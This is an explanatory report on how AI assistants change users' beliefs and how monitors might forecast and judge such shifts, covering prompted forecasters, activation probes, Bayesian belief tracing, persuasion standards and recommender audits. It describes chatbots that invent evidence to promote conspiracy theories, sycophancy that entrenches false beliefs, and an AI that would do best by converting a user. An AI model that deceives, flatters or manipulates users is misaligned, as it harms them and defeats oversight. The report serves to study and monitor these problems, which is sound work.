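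The models made different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted arguments that had failed, and GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had worked. All the models predicted fewer changes of mind when asked to judge as outside observers, which is closer to a monitor's position. Real posters responded more to replies that brought in new material, while the models responded more to replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' judgments also matched one another much more than they matched people's, so averaging them would probably preserve many of the errors.

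This task was harder than PUPPET's because the models saw one reply and nothing the poster wrote afterwards. The labels are also crude, since a poster who became somewhat less sure might not have marked the reply. Stronger models released since then may not forecast belief change better, because general ability was a poor guide to accuracy in the study by Pohl and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, was at least as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly more accurate than GPT-5.2.

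Using a model to play the user creates a further problem when the model's instructions fix the outcome. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) gives the example of τ-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers. Each customer is given a goal and told to end the conversation only once the agent has met it, so the customer cannot lose interest or refuse. A forecaster built on such users couldn't predict that someone will dismiss a sales pitch.

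### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

Asking a language model for a forecast after every message is expensive, and companies already have to limit the computation their monitors use. A linear probe is a much cheaper method. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists and calculates a probability:

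probability of persuasion = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained such a probe on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They had GPT-4o write about 100 conversations in which one speaker persuaded the other and about 100 in which the attempt failed. They ran these through Llama, collected the activations from one of its later layers, and trained the probe to separate the two groups. They could then plot the probability of persuasion after each turn of a new conversation.

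Researchers tested a probe that estimates the probability that a listener has been persuaded. They used conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give money to charity, and checked the estimates against whether the listener decided to donate. In one failed attempt, the probability dropped sharply when the listener wrote "I just can't see doing that", but rose again at the end when the two people wished each other a nice day. The probe had apparently learned to associate friendliness with persuasion. A monitor with the same fault might classify users as persuaded because they were polite.

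The probe separated successful from unsuccessful attempts best in the middle of these human conversations, where most of the persuasion took place. In conversations between two AI models, it did best near the end and reached perfect accuracy on the second-to-last turn. Training on invented conversations can therefore give a misleading picture of when people change their minds. The charity test also included extra unsuccessful conversations written by GPT-4.1, because most of the original human conversations had ended in a donation.

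Probes matched or beat prompting at several of the tasks in the study, and they ran much faster. That speed depends on already having the activations, which an assistant produces anyway while writing its replies, so its developer could add a probe with very little extra computation. But this probe learned to recognise success or failure, and the charity test checked it against a donation rather than a belief rating. To forecast belief shift, a developer would have to train it on people's belief ratings, and the study doesn't show how accurate it would then be.

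### Tracing a belief message by message

Probabilistic belief tracing keeps an explicit estimate of what a person believes and updates it after each message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this method and reports experiments that recorded how people's beliefs changed during a conversation.

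In most of these experiments, GPT-5 argued against the participant's starting view over four turns. Participants rated the statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages, and at the end. The researchers collected 255 such conversations. In a group of 84 people who discussed whether social media are making people stupid, 44 barely moved, finishing about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The other 40 moved by about 44 points on average. Most of that movement came early, and they then drifted part of the way back. For people like them, a forecast made after the first message or two might overestimate the final shift, and a forecast made at the end would come after the point when stepping in could help most.

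The researchers then built a simulated person. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a set of beliefs with probabilities attached and links showing how each belief depends on others. For the statement about social media, one related belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention spans. After every message from the persuader, the simulation goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. For each claim, it estimates which beliefs the claim concerns, how relevant it is to them, whether it helps or hurts the persuader's case, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
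2. The simulation raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, and the change spreads through the network to the main statement.
3. A language model writes the simulated person's reply, based on the updated beliefs.

In the second step, the simulation calculates the strength of a claim as *f* = (*φ* ÷ 3) × *r*, where *φ* is its rhetorical force for this person and *r* is its relevance, from 0 to 1. The claim's direction is *u* = 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* runs from 0, if the claim completely undermines the persuader's case, to 1, if it completely supports it. The simulation then multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + *fu* if *u* is positive, or divides them by 1 + *f*|*u*| if *u* is negative.

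Suppose a persuader claims that children who watch short videos can no longer finish a page of a book. Let *φ* be 2, *r* be 0.75 and *p* be 0.9, so *f* is 0.5, *u* is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4. If the simulated person was 40 percent sure that short videos reduce attention spans, the claim raises her odds from 0.67 to 0.93, which makes her 48 percent sure. Suppose also that she would be 80 percent sure that social media make people stupid if she knew that short videos reduce attention spans, and 30 percent sure if she knew that they don't. Her belief in the main statement then rises from 50 to 54 percent.

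A reviewer could follow this calculation to see which claim moved which belief, which isn't possible with a forecast of 54 alone. The simulation could also try out possible next messages during a live conversation, although Moore and colleagues did not use it for this.

The evidence that the Bayesian simulator resembles real people is mixed. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for a language model playing the part. That rating doesn't measure how well the simulator predicts a particular person, so the researchers also gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real participants and compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator and 0.145 for the two competing language models. Moore and colleagues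 treat such small gaps, measured on a single statement, as a pilot result. Using another real person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151, only slightly worse than the simulators.

The Bayesian simulator did have a clear advantage against a bad persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" every turn. Language models playing a user moved further in response to this than to GPT-5's real arguments, and in one case the belief moved by 89 points. The Bayesian simulator moved less. Anyone who uses a plain language model to simulate the user therefore risks flagging harmless repetition and missing skilled persuasion.

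Someone would have to build a network for each statement in advance, which seems impractical for an assistant that people ask about almost anything. Moore and colleagues also warn that repeated questions can themselves change people's answers. A monitor could avoid that problem by not asking questions, but then it would have no ratings with which to correct its estimates.

### Flips, reinforcement and confidence

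All of these methods reduce a change of mind to a single number or a yes-or-no answer, which can hide important differences. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people factual claims and opinions. The participants rated each one on a slider, read a short AI response and rated it again. The slider could not be left at 50, so everyone had to take a side. The researchers sorted the answers into five types. The examples in the table assume that the AI supported the statement.

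| Type of change | Example | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flip: the person switches to the AI's side | 40 → 70 | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement: the person already agreed and becomes surer | 70 → 90 | 28.7% |
| Weakening: the person still disagrees but less strongly | 10 → 40 | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | 70 → 70 | 22.1% |
| Deviation: the person moves away from the AI's position | 70 → 55 | 19.3% |

Reinforcement was the most common type, and a monitor that detected only changes of side would miss all of it. A monitor that measured only the size of a shift would not distinguish the flip from the weakening in these examples, since both are 30 points. Very confident responses moved people's ratings towards the AI's position, but were less effective than responses in a neutral tone at making people change sides.

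Some deviations occurred because participants misunderstood the AI. When Wu and colleagues sorted the answers by what participants *thought* the AI had said, the share of deviations fell from 19.3 to 12.2 percent. A forecaster that correctly understands a reply can still mispredict its effect if the user misreads it.

A scale that stops at 100 also can record little reinforcement in people who already hold a strong belief. If the engineer had started at 95, the assistant could have raised his rating by at most 5 points, even if he went from enjoying his theory to mortgaging his house to publish it. A separate confidence rating can capture some of this change. PUPPET collected one, but its forecasting test covered only belief, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict growing certainty.

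### Does the shift last?

PUPPET had no follow-up, but studies that did contact people again have found very different amounts of fading:

- *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of political conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month.
- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), only about 14 percent of the AI's persuasive effect remained when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. In a separate fundraising experiment, they could not detect any effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.
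- *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that an AI tutor was initially better than a textbook at correcting false beliefs, but much of its lead had gone after two months. Both still did better than no correction.
- In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), people became more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large two weeks later.

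These studies cover different subjects and lengths of time, so they don't provide a single rate of decay that a monitor could apply. They also measure how much of a group's average effect remains. If 40 percent remains, everyone may have kept 40 percent of their shift, or some people may have kept all of it while others kept none. A monitor would need to tell these people apart, so developers would have to train it on ratings collected weeks later.

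Most of this evidence also comes from one or two short conversations. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, and each new session could renew a belief before it had time to fade. How much a change of belief fades after a single chat is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a delusional spiral.

### Forecast and cause

A forecast can be accurate even if the conversation did not cause the change. If a user asks about a bank on the morning newspapers report its collapse, a monitor might correctly predict that he will trust the bank less by evening, but he would have lost that trust even without talking to the assistant.

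*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports both an association and a causal effect. The researchers studied conversations meant to debunk conspiracy theories about the Kirk assassination. They estimated how strongly people's immediate changes of belief, whatever their cause, were related to what they believed a month later. They note that this relationship is not itself a causal effect, because something else could have influenced both ratings. The causal evidence comes from a separate comparison of randomly assigned groups, in which people who had the debunking conversation scored about 3 points lower than the control groups a month later on a 100-point measure of general conspiracy belief.

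Random assignment makes this possible because the groups differ only by chance before the conversation. The control group determines what the result means. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. This helps separate the assistant's influence from the effect of thinking about the subject. In Moore and colleagues' control group, people rated one statement while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Arguments about the statement can't explain any change in those ratings, but the group had only nine people.

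In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, opinions became more pro-feminist even when the assistant had no assigned position. An effect-based monitor would therefore need to examine ordinary conversations as well as those meant to persuade. Nearly all of the assistants were sycophantic, but sycophancy was not associated with how far opinions moved, so a sycophancy score would have been a poor substitute for a forecast of belief change on this topic.

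PUPPET had neutral chatbots but no group that went without a conversation. Its forecasts cover the whole difference between two ratings, including regression to the mean and whatever participants would have concluded by thinking about the question on their own. A control group would not fully solve this problem for a monitor that reads transcripts, because people who never had a conversation have no transcript from which to forecast their beliefs.

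One way around this is to randomise in the middle of a conversation. Researchers could let volunteers talk to an assistant for forty messages, then switch a random half of them to a more sceptical assistant. The two groups would have similar transcripts up to that point, and everyone would rate the same statement at the end. A model trained on the results could estimate how much more a person would believe the statement if the original assistant continued than if the sceptical one took over. The estimate would still be an average for people with similar conversations, because no experiment can observe both endings for the same person.

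## Which changes of belief should count as harm?

Good teachers and manipulators both change people's beliefs, so even a perfect forecast of how far a belief will shift would not be enough to identify harmful conversations. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first of the paper's four experiments, average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Shifts of at least 40 points occurred in 16 percent of people when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for the theory. With groups of equal size, a monitor that flagged only shifts of 40 points or more would therefore flag more than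 twice as many helpful conversations as harmful ones.

Treating all persuasion as harm would not work either. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that an assistant rewarded for leaving people's views alone might stop them from changing their minds even when they want to. A monitor needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. The four main candidates are accuracy, process, endorsement and agreement with informed deliberation.

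### Did the belief become truer?

Accuracy is the simplest standard. If the correct rating is 0 for a false statement and 100 for a true one, a change is good when it brings the person's rating closer to the correct one. Going from 55 to 43 on a false conspiracy theory is an improvement of 12 points, and going from 55 to 69 is a worsening of 14. The best argument for this standard is that people often use assistants to find things out, and a false belief can hurt them however they came to hold it.

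Under this standard, persuasion that helps people also doesn't count as harm. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to talk them out of it, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic. Belief fell by about 20 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent in the control group. In the first experiment, the researchers did not detect that the effect had faded after two months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and the other as misleading. Belief did not fall significantly among participants who had named real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, but there were too few of them for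 a firm result.

Chatbots can also persuade people of things that are false, as the 2026 experiments with 3,996 Americans show. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, but the ordinary version was about as persuasive when promoting a theory (belief rose 11.9 points) as when debunking one (belief fell 12.9 points). Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they were told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

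When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0. Part of the difference came from conversations in which it no longer argued for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it had about 64 percent of its earlier effect. It often did so by presenting true facts without their context, much like the selective chatbot in the model by Chandra and colleagues.

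The debunking conversations also contain a hard case for accuracy as the standard. When GPT-4o had no safeguards, about 12 percent of the checkable claims it made *against* conspiracy theories were false. Someone who gave up a theory because of an invented study would hold a truer belief about the theory but would also have been deceived. In principle, the monitor should score every belief that changed, including belief in the invented study. But it would have to forecast which claims the user accepted, and the average conversation contained about a dozen checkable claims that bore on the theory.

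Many statements also haven't been settled as true or false, so someone has to judge what rating the evidence justifies. Suppose that rating is 30 for the claim that a new drug works. A user who moves from 55 to 5 is 25 points from it both before and after, so the change is neither good nor bad by this measure.

### Was the influence open and addressed to reasons?

Under a process standard, whether a change of belief counts as harm depends on how it came about. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals and respects the person's autonomy, whereas manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. This explains why the invented study was wrong even though it led to a truer belief. The standard can also apply where nobody knows the truth.

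The difficulty is defining manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives counterexamples to all the main definitions.

| Definition of manipulation | What it covers well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Subliminal messages, misdirection | Misses nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice |
| Non-rational influence | Playing on unconscious motives | Includes graphic warnings about smoking, or dressing up for an interview |
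| Trickery | Iago convincing Othello that his wife is unfaithful | Misses peer pressure and emotional blackmail |
| Pressure | Nagging, emotional blackmail | Misses pure misdirection |

One response is to combine definitions, so that influence is manipulative if it either deceives people or exploits a weakness. But *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives an example that is hard to classify even under a combined definition. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she deliberately doesn't mention them. Everything she says is true, and she sincerely believes that her arguments are sound and her conclusion is right.

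Breakey argues that Anna still wrongs Bob, because Bob thinks he is deciding on all the evidence he would find relevant. Anna's method fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", since it works only if Bob doesn't know about it. Breakey's verdict changes if Bob knows Anna is acting as an advocate, as with a salesperson or a politician, or if she ran out of time and chose her most important points. The exception for advocates will rarely excuse an assistant that presents itself as a neutral source. The exception for brevity could apply to any answer, because every answer leaves something out, and a transcript may not show why.

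Chatbots raise a further problem because many definitions of manipulation require intention, and the retired engineer's chatbot had no plan to convince him of anything. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a system's output can count as manipulation when no human intended the influence. A monitor could avoid this question by testing whether the assistant's replies depend on the evidence or on what the user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, observe that a chatbot will probably agree with you whether you ask if films are getting longer or shorter. A company could copy a conversation, reverse the opinion the user expresses and compare the replies. If the assistant praises both the engineer's theory and the opposite theory, its praise isn't evidence for either one.

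This test would catch flattery but not an assistant that pushes everyone towards the same product. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks cannot yet reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. Similar interventions can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on whose interests they serve and what the user understands.

### Would the person approve of the change?

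The endorsement standard leaves the judgement to the user. It rests on an idea of autonomy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, rather than ones produced by manipulative or distorting forces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on a similar idea in describing rational persuasion as leading people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. This standard is appealing because no company has to decide what is true or valuable. It also suits changes of values. Sharma and colleagues classed some value judgements as not really the user's own, and that category would be hard to define without a similar standard.

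But the conversation may change the person doing the endorsing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary man called Bob whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, but once converted he wants it always to do so. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, the first step scores −100 points and each later step scores 100. Over ten steps the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the system does best by converting him.

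*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person supports the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. Bob's conversion could pass this test. Judging it only by his original preferences would prevent this, but that approach would also rule out changes for the better. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns its user Charlie's preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Research on recommender systems has instead tried defining some "safe shifts" in advance.

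A better version of the standard would be whether the person still accepts the belief after learning how they came to hold it. The 2026 conspiracy experiments provide a rough test. After the chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In the fourth, people who had heard a debunking also got corrections, and the effect of the debunking lasted. The beliefs that rested on better evidence therefore persisted, as a defender of endorsement would hope. But the corrections were also persuasive conversations with an AI, so the results don't show what people would have concluded on their own.

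An ordinary satisfaction rating is a poor substitute for this kind of reflection. In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. But across all four experiments, participants gave the debunking chatbot higher overall ratings in conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions. Batista and Griffiths describe earlier research in which people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, even though those replies had made their attitudes more extreme.

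### What would informed discussion have produced?

The deliberation standard compares a change of belief with what happens when people study a question properly and discuss it with others. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, take their comparison from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A deliberative poll has four main steps:

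1. Organisers recruit a random, representative sample of citizens and ask for their views on specific proposals.
2. The participants receive balanced briefing materials.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. They give their views again.

This standard is attractive for political questions because people who disagree about the right answer may still agree that this is a fair way to look for it.

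Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023. The polls had 2,460 participants in total and covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics with their model, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation.

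About 44 percent of those who discussed a poll topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average change, ignoring direction, was 0.94 points on the questions about US policy and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Proposals that gained support in the original polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models, and chance would not easily explain the association. The association did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants enjoyed some of them much more than others.

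The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls on US policy, but it did not narrow detectably in the conversations. People's views also became slightly more spread out in the conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain this, because a chatbot may challenge people less than a fellow citizen with opposing views would. They did not test that explanation.

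A model might also do better than the poll by giving people an important fact that the briefing materials left out, which could move them in the opposite direction for a good reason. Hewitt and colleagues reply that researchers should investigate large differences one by one, and that companies should not train models to match the polls. A match doesn't guarantee good influence either, since a model could move people in the same direction as a poll with faulty arguments. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance.

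The bigger limitation for a monitor of live conversations is that the polls provide averages. Suppose a poll raised average support for ranked-choice voting from 5 to 6. Some participants will have moved the other way for sensible reasons, so one user's drop from 5 to 4 isn't evidence that anything went wrong. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years.

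### Who decides on politics, religion and values?

*DeliberationBench* includes proposals for a wealth tax and for fining people who don't vote. Facts matter to both, but fact-checking can't settle either question. Changes in religious belief are even harder to judge, because one person may see a loss of faith as a disaster and another may see it as a liberation. Shen and colleagues note that the interests of individuals and society can also conflict. An assistant that talks someone out of a considered personal choice may benefit the public while treating that person paternalistically.

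A company that chooses the standard for such questions gains power over opinion. Suppose its monitor flagged conversations that made people more hostile to a wealth tax but ignored those that made them friendlier to it. The company would correct its assistant in only one direction, and each correction could look like a safety improvement. The effect could be large because most chatbot users rely on the same few chatbots. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) warn that an update to one of these models could move the beliefs of a whole population in the same direction.

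Companies already make such decisions about how their assistants behave. Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have in *Claude's Constitution*, which is the final authority on the company's vision for the model. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the constitution's hierarchy, with Anthropic at the top, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. Outsiders can criticise the document because it is public, but Anthropic still makes the decisions.

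Users could choose their own standard instead, but someone like the engineer might switch off any warning about his theory once he believed it. Alternatively, a panel of citizens could decide which questions a monitor should treat as settled. As a partial precedent, one of the four polls in *DeliberationBench* asked 393 Americans to deliberate on how chatbots should behave, including which sources and perspectives they should draw on. The choice of experts and briefing materials would still influence the panel, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge about their own standard, but the company whose assistant is being monitored would not be the only one choosing the standard.

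On contested questions, the safest rule is for the monitor to ignore the direction in which a user's belief changes and check only the process that changed it. It should apply the same threshold to a user who becomes more religious as to one who becomes less so.

### Harm that leaves no shift

A conversation can also do harm by leaving a false belief unchanged. Suppose a user rates their belief in a false statement at 70 both before and after talking to an assistant, so the belief shift is zero. If a better source would have brought the rating down to 30, the assistant's effect relative to that baseline is 70 − 30 = +40.

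Batista and Griffiths demonstrated this kind of entrenched error with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot gave them new sequences. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" learns very little from 8, 10, 12, but can rule the guess out after seeing 2, 8, 14. When the chatbot used random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With GPT-5.1 behaving normally, only 5.9 percent did. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots instructed to be sycophantic.

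The paper's mathematical analysis shows why averages could hide this harm. Suppose people are on average 60 percent confident in one wrong rule and 40 percent confident in another. Each person guesses one of the rules with those probabilities, the chatbot supplies an example generated from that guess, and the person treats it as independent evidence. The updates cancel out, so average confidence stays at 60 and 40 percent. Yet anyone who keeps receiving examples that fit their own first guess becomes increasingly certain of it.

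Belief offloading is another harm that a before-and-after rating can miss. Guingrich and colleagues define it as handing over to an AI system the work of forming, maintaining or revising a belief. To meet their definition, a person must adopt the belief because of what the system said, then reason or act on it, and continue to do so over time. In one of their examples, a user asks for help wording a message to a romantic partner, and the assistant adds that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument on that basis and gradually comes to treat the partner's disrespect as a fact. Later conversations might each begin and end with the same rating, because the assistant is only maintaining a belief it helped to create.

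One objection is that everyone takes beliefs from doctors, newspapers and encyclopedias. Guingrich and colleagues answer that human testimony passes on a belief that someone already holds, while an AI system generates a new one. This answer is not very convincing, since a doctor also forms a new opinion about each patient. Their distinction between offloading and delegation is more useful. Someone who asks an assistant to collect the arguments for and against a policy, and then decides, is delegating the research. Someone who accepts the policy mainly because the assistant approves of it has offloaded the belief, and may be unable to explain it.

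Guingrich and colleagues describe this conceptually but do not measure how often it happens. Researchers could test for it by asking people to defend a belief without the assistant's help, or by telling them that the assistant had changed its answer and seeing whether they changed theirs. A monitor that only reads transcripts could not run either test.

### What an automated system could judge

Accuracy is the easiest standard to automate when the facts are settled. Costello and colleagues used an AI system with web access to rate 95,707 claims, so large-scale checking is already practical. People would still have to decide which questions are settled and how much confidence the evidence supports.

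An automated system could also apply parts of the process standard, for example by reversing the user's stated opinion and comparing the assistant's replies, or by checking for invented evidence. Human reviewers would be better at judging whether an omission was misleading or whether the user understood that the assistant was acting as an advocate. The endorsement standard requires asking the user, ideally after explaining how the conversation may have influenced them. The deliberation standard is suited to testing a whole model before release. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to make this testing cheaper by using simulated users and running a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. Relying on the simulation in this way is risky, because simulated people have performed poorly in other studies.

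The standards will sometimes give different results, so a monitor also needs a rule for combining them. Flagging only conversations that fail on both accuracy and process would catch the engineer, whose belief is false and whose chatbot would probably have praised the opposite theory just as warmly. It would miss an assistant that openly gives its reasons and convinces a parent of the wrong dose of a medicine. For facts like that, where a mistake could injure someone, failing on accuracy should be enough to flag a conversation. On contested questions, only process should count. Some questions, such as whether a new vaccine is worth having, combine a fact about risk with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A person would have to separate those parts before a monitor could apply either rule.

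## What have audits of recommender systems taught about measuring influence?

A recommender system predicts how likely a user is to click on, watch or share each item, and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top of the feed. Since it can also increase engagement by changing what people like, researchers were trying to measure its influence well before chat assistants became popular.

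These researchers needed a way to forecast how a system will change people and a baseline to compare the change with. A chat monitor needs both too.

### Simulating users before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing a new recommender on simulated users before real users see it. The paper represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, *u*, and an item as another list, *x*. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the user, *x·u*. If a user's preferences are 3 for cooking and 1 for politics, or (3, 1), a cooking video (1, 0) is worth 3 to her and a political video (0, 1) is worth 1.

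Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method works backwards from choices:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user picked.
2. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from that history. The estimate is good if it correctly predicts which item the user picks next.
3. Let the new recommender offer items to a simulated user, use the network to simulate a choice, and add both to the user's history.
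4. Repeat the third step and record where the user's preferences go.

The second step depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, such as that people are more likely to pick items they value more. The third step is also risky, because the network learned from people using old recommenders and has to predict what they will do with a new one. A forecaster for chat would have the same problem whenever a company updated its assistant.

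Carroll and colleagues don't try to define which changes are bad. They list a few changes that they trust, called safe shifts, and treat a large departure from these as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is whatever change would happen if the recommender showed items at random, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is:

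D = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ(safe)]

*x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t* under the new recommender, *u*ₜ is her preferences at that step, and *u*ₜ(safe) is what her preferences would have been under the safe shift. E is the average over many simulated runs, and Σ is the sum over all steps. The formula measures how much more users value their choices with the preferences the recommender gave them than they would have with the safe preferences.

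Suppose the recommender has changed the cooking fan's preferences to 1 for cooking and 4 for politics, and she picks a political video. The video is worth 4 to her now but would have been worth 1 under her original preferences, so this step adds 3 to the distance.

To test the method, the researchers created simulated users who followed rules adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose convenient preferences. They trained and checked the network on 10,000 histories of ten steps each. They then compared a short-term recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with long-term ones that planned ahead. One of the long-term recommenders received a penalty for moving users away from the two safe shifts. Subtracting the paper's reported scores from one another gives these distances:

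| Recommender | Engagement | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it also moved users furthest. The penalty almost eliminated the distance but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

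These figures come from recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves and scored with the users' true rules. A real company would have to rely on the neural network for both training and scoring. When the researchers did so, the network still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it greatly overestimated the score of the unpenalised recommender, the one that most needed to be flagged, giving it 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52).

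The researchers ran all of this in simulation because nobody can observe real people's preferences, so they could not have checked the estimates against them. They also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would benefit the recommender. The experiment is good evidence that the method can work if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how much real recommenders change people.

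### Comparing a feed with a baseline feed

*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes an audit that compares the feed a platform shows with a baseline feed of content the user has agreed to see, such as posts from the accounts they follow. The audit doesn't forecast anyone's preferences. The platform passes if the two feeds carry similar enough information. Cen and colleagues call this decision robustness, because nobody should be able to tell with confidence from a user's later decisions which feed the user saw.

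The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor invents a user, with a list of followed accounts and a history of clicks.
2. The platform produces both its own feed and the baseline feed for that user, with *m* posts in each.
3. The auditor fits the same type of statistical model to each feed, which gives two estimates, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂.
4. The platform fails if the estimates are too far apart for any of the invented users.

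When the model has just one unknown number, "too far apart" means:

(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)² × *I* > (2 ÷ *m*) × *c*

*I* is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the unknown number can be estimated from a single post. The auditor calculates the left side twice, once with the Fisher information for each estimate, and the platform fails if either result is over the threshold. The cut-off *c* comes from a standard statistical distribution called chi-squared and depends on how many false accusations the auditor will accept. If the auditor accepts a false accusation rate of 5 percent per invented user, *c* is 3.84.

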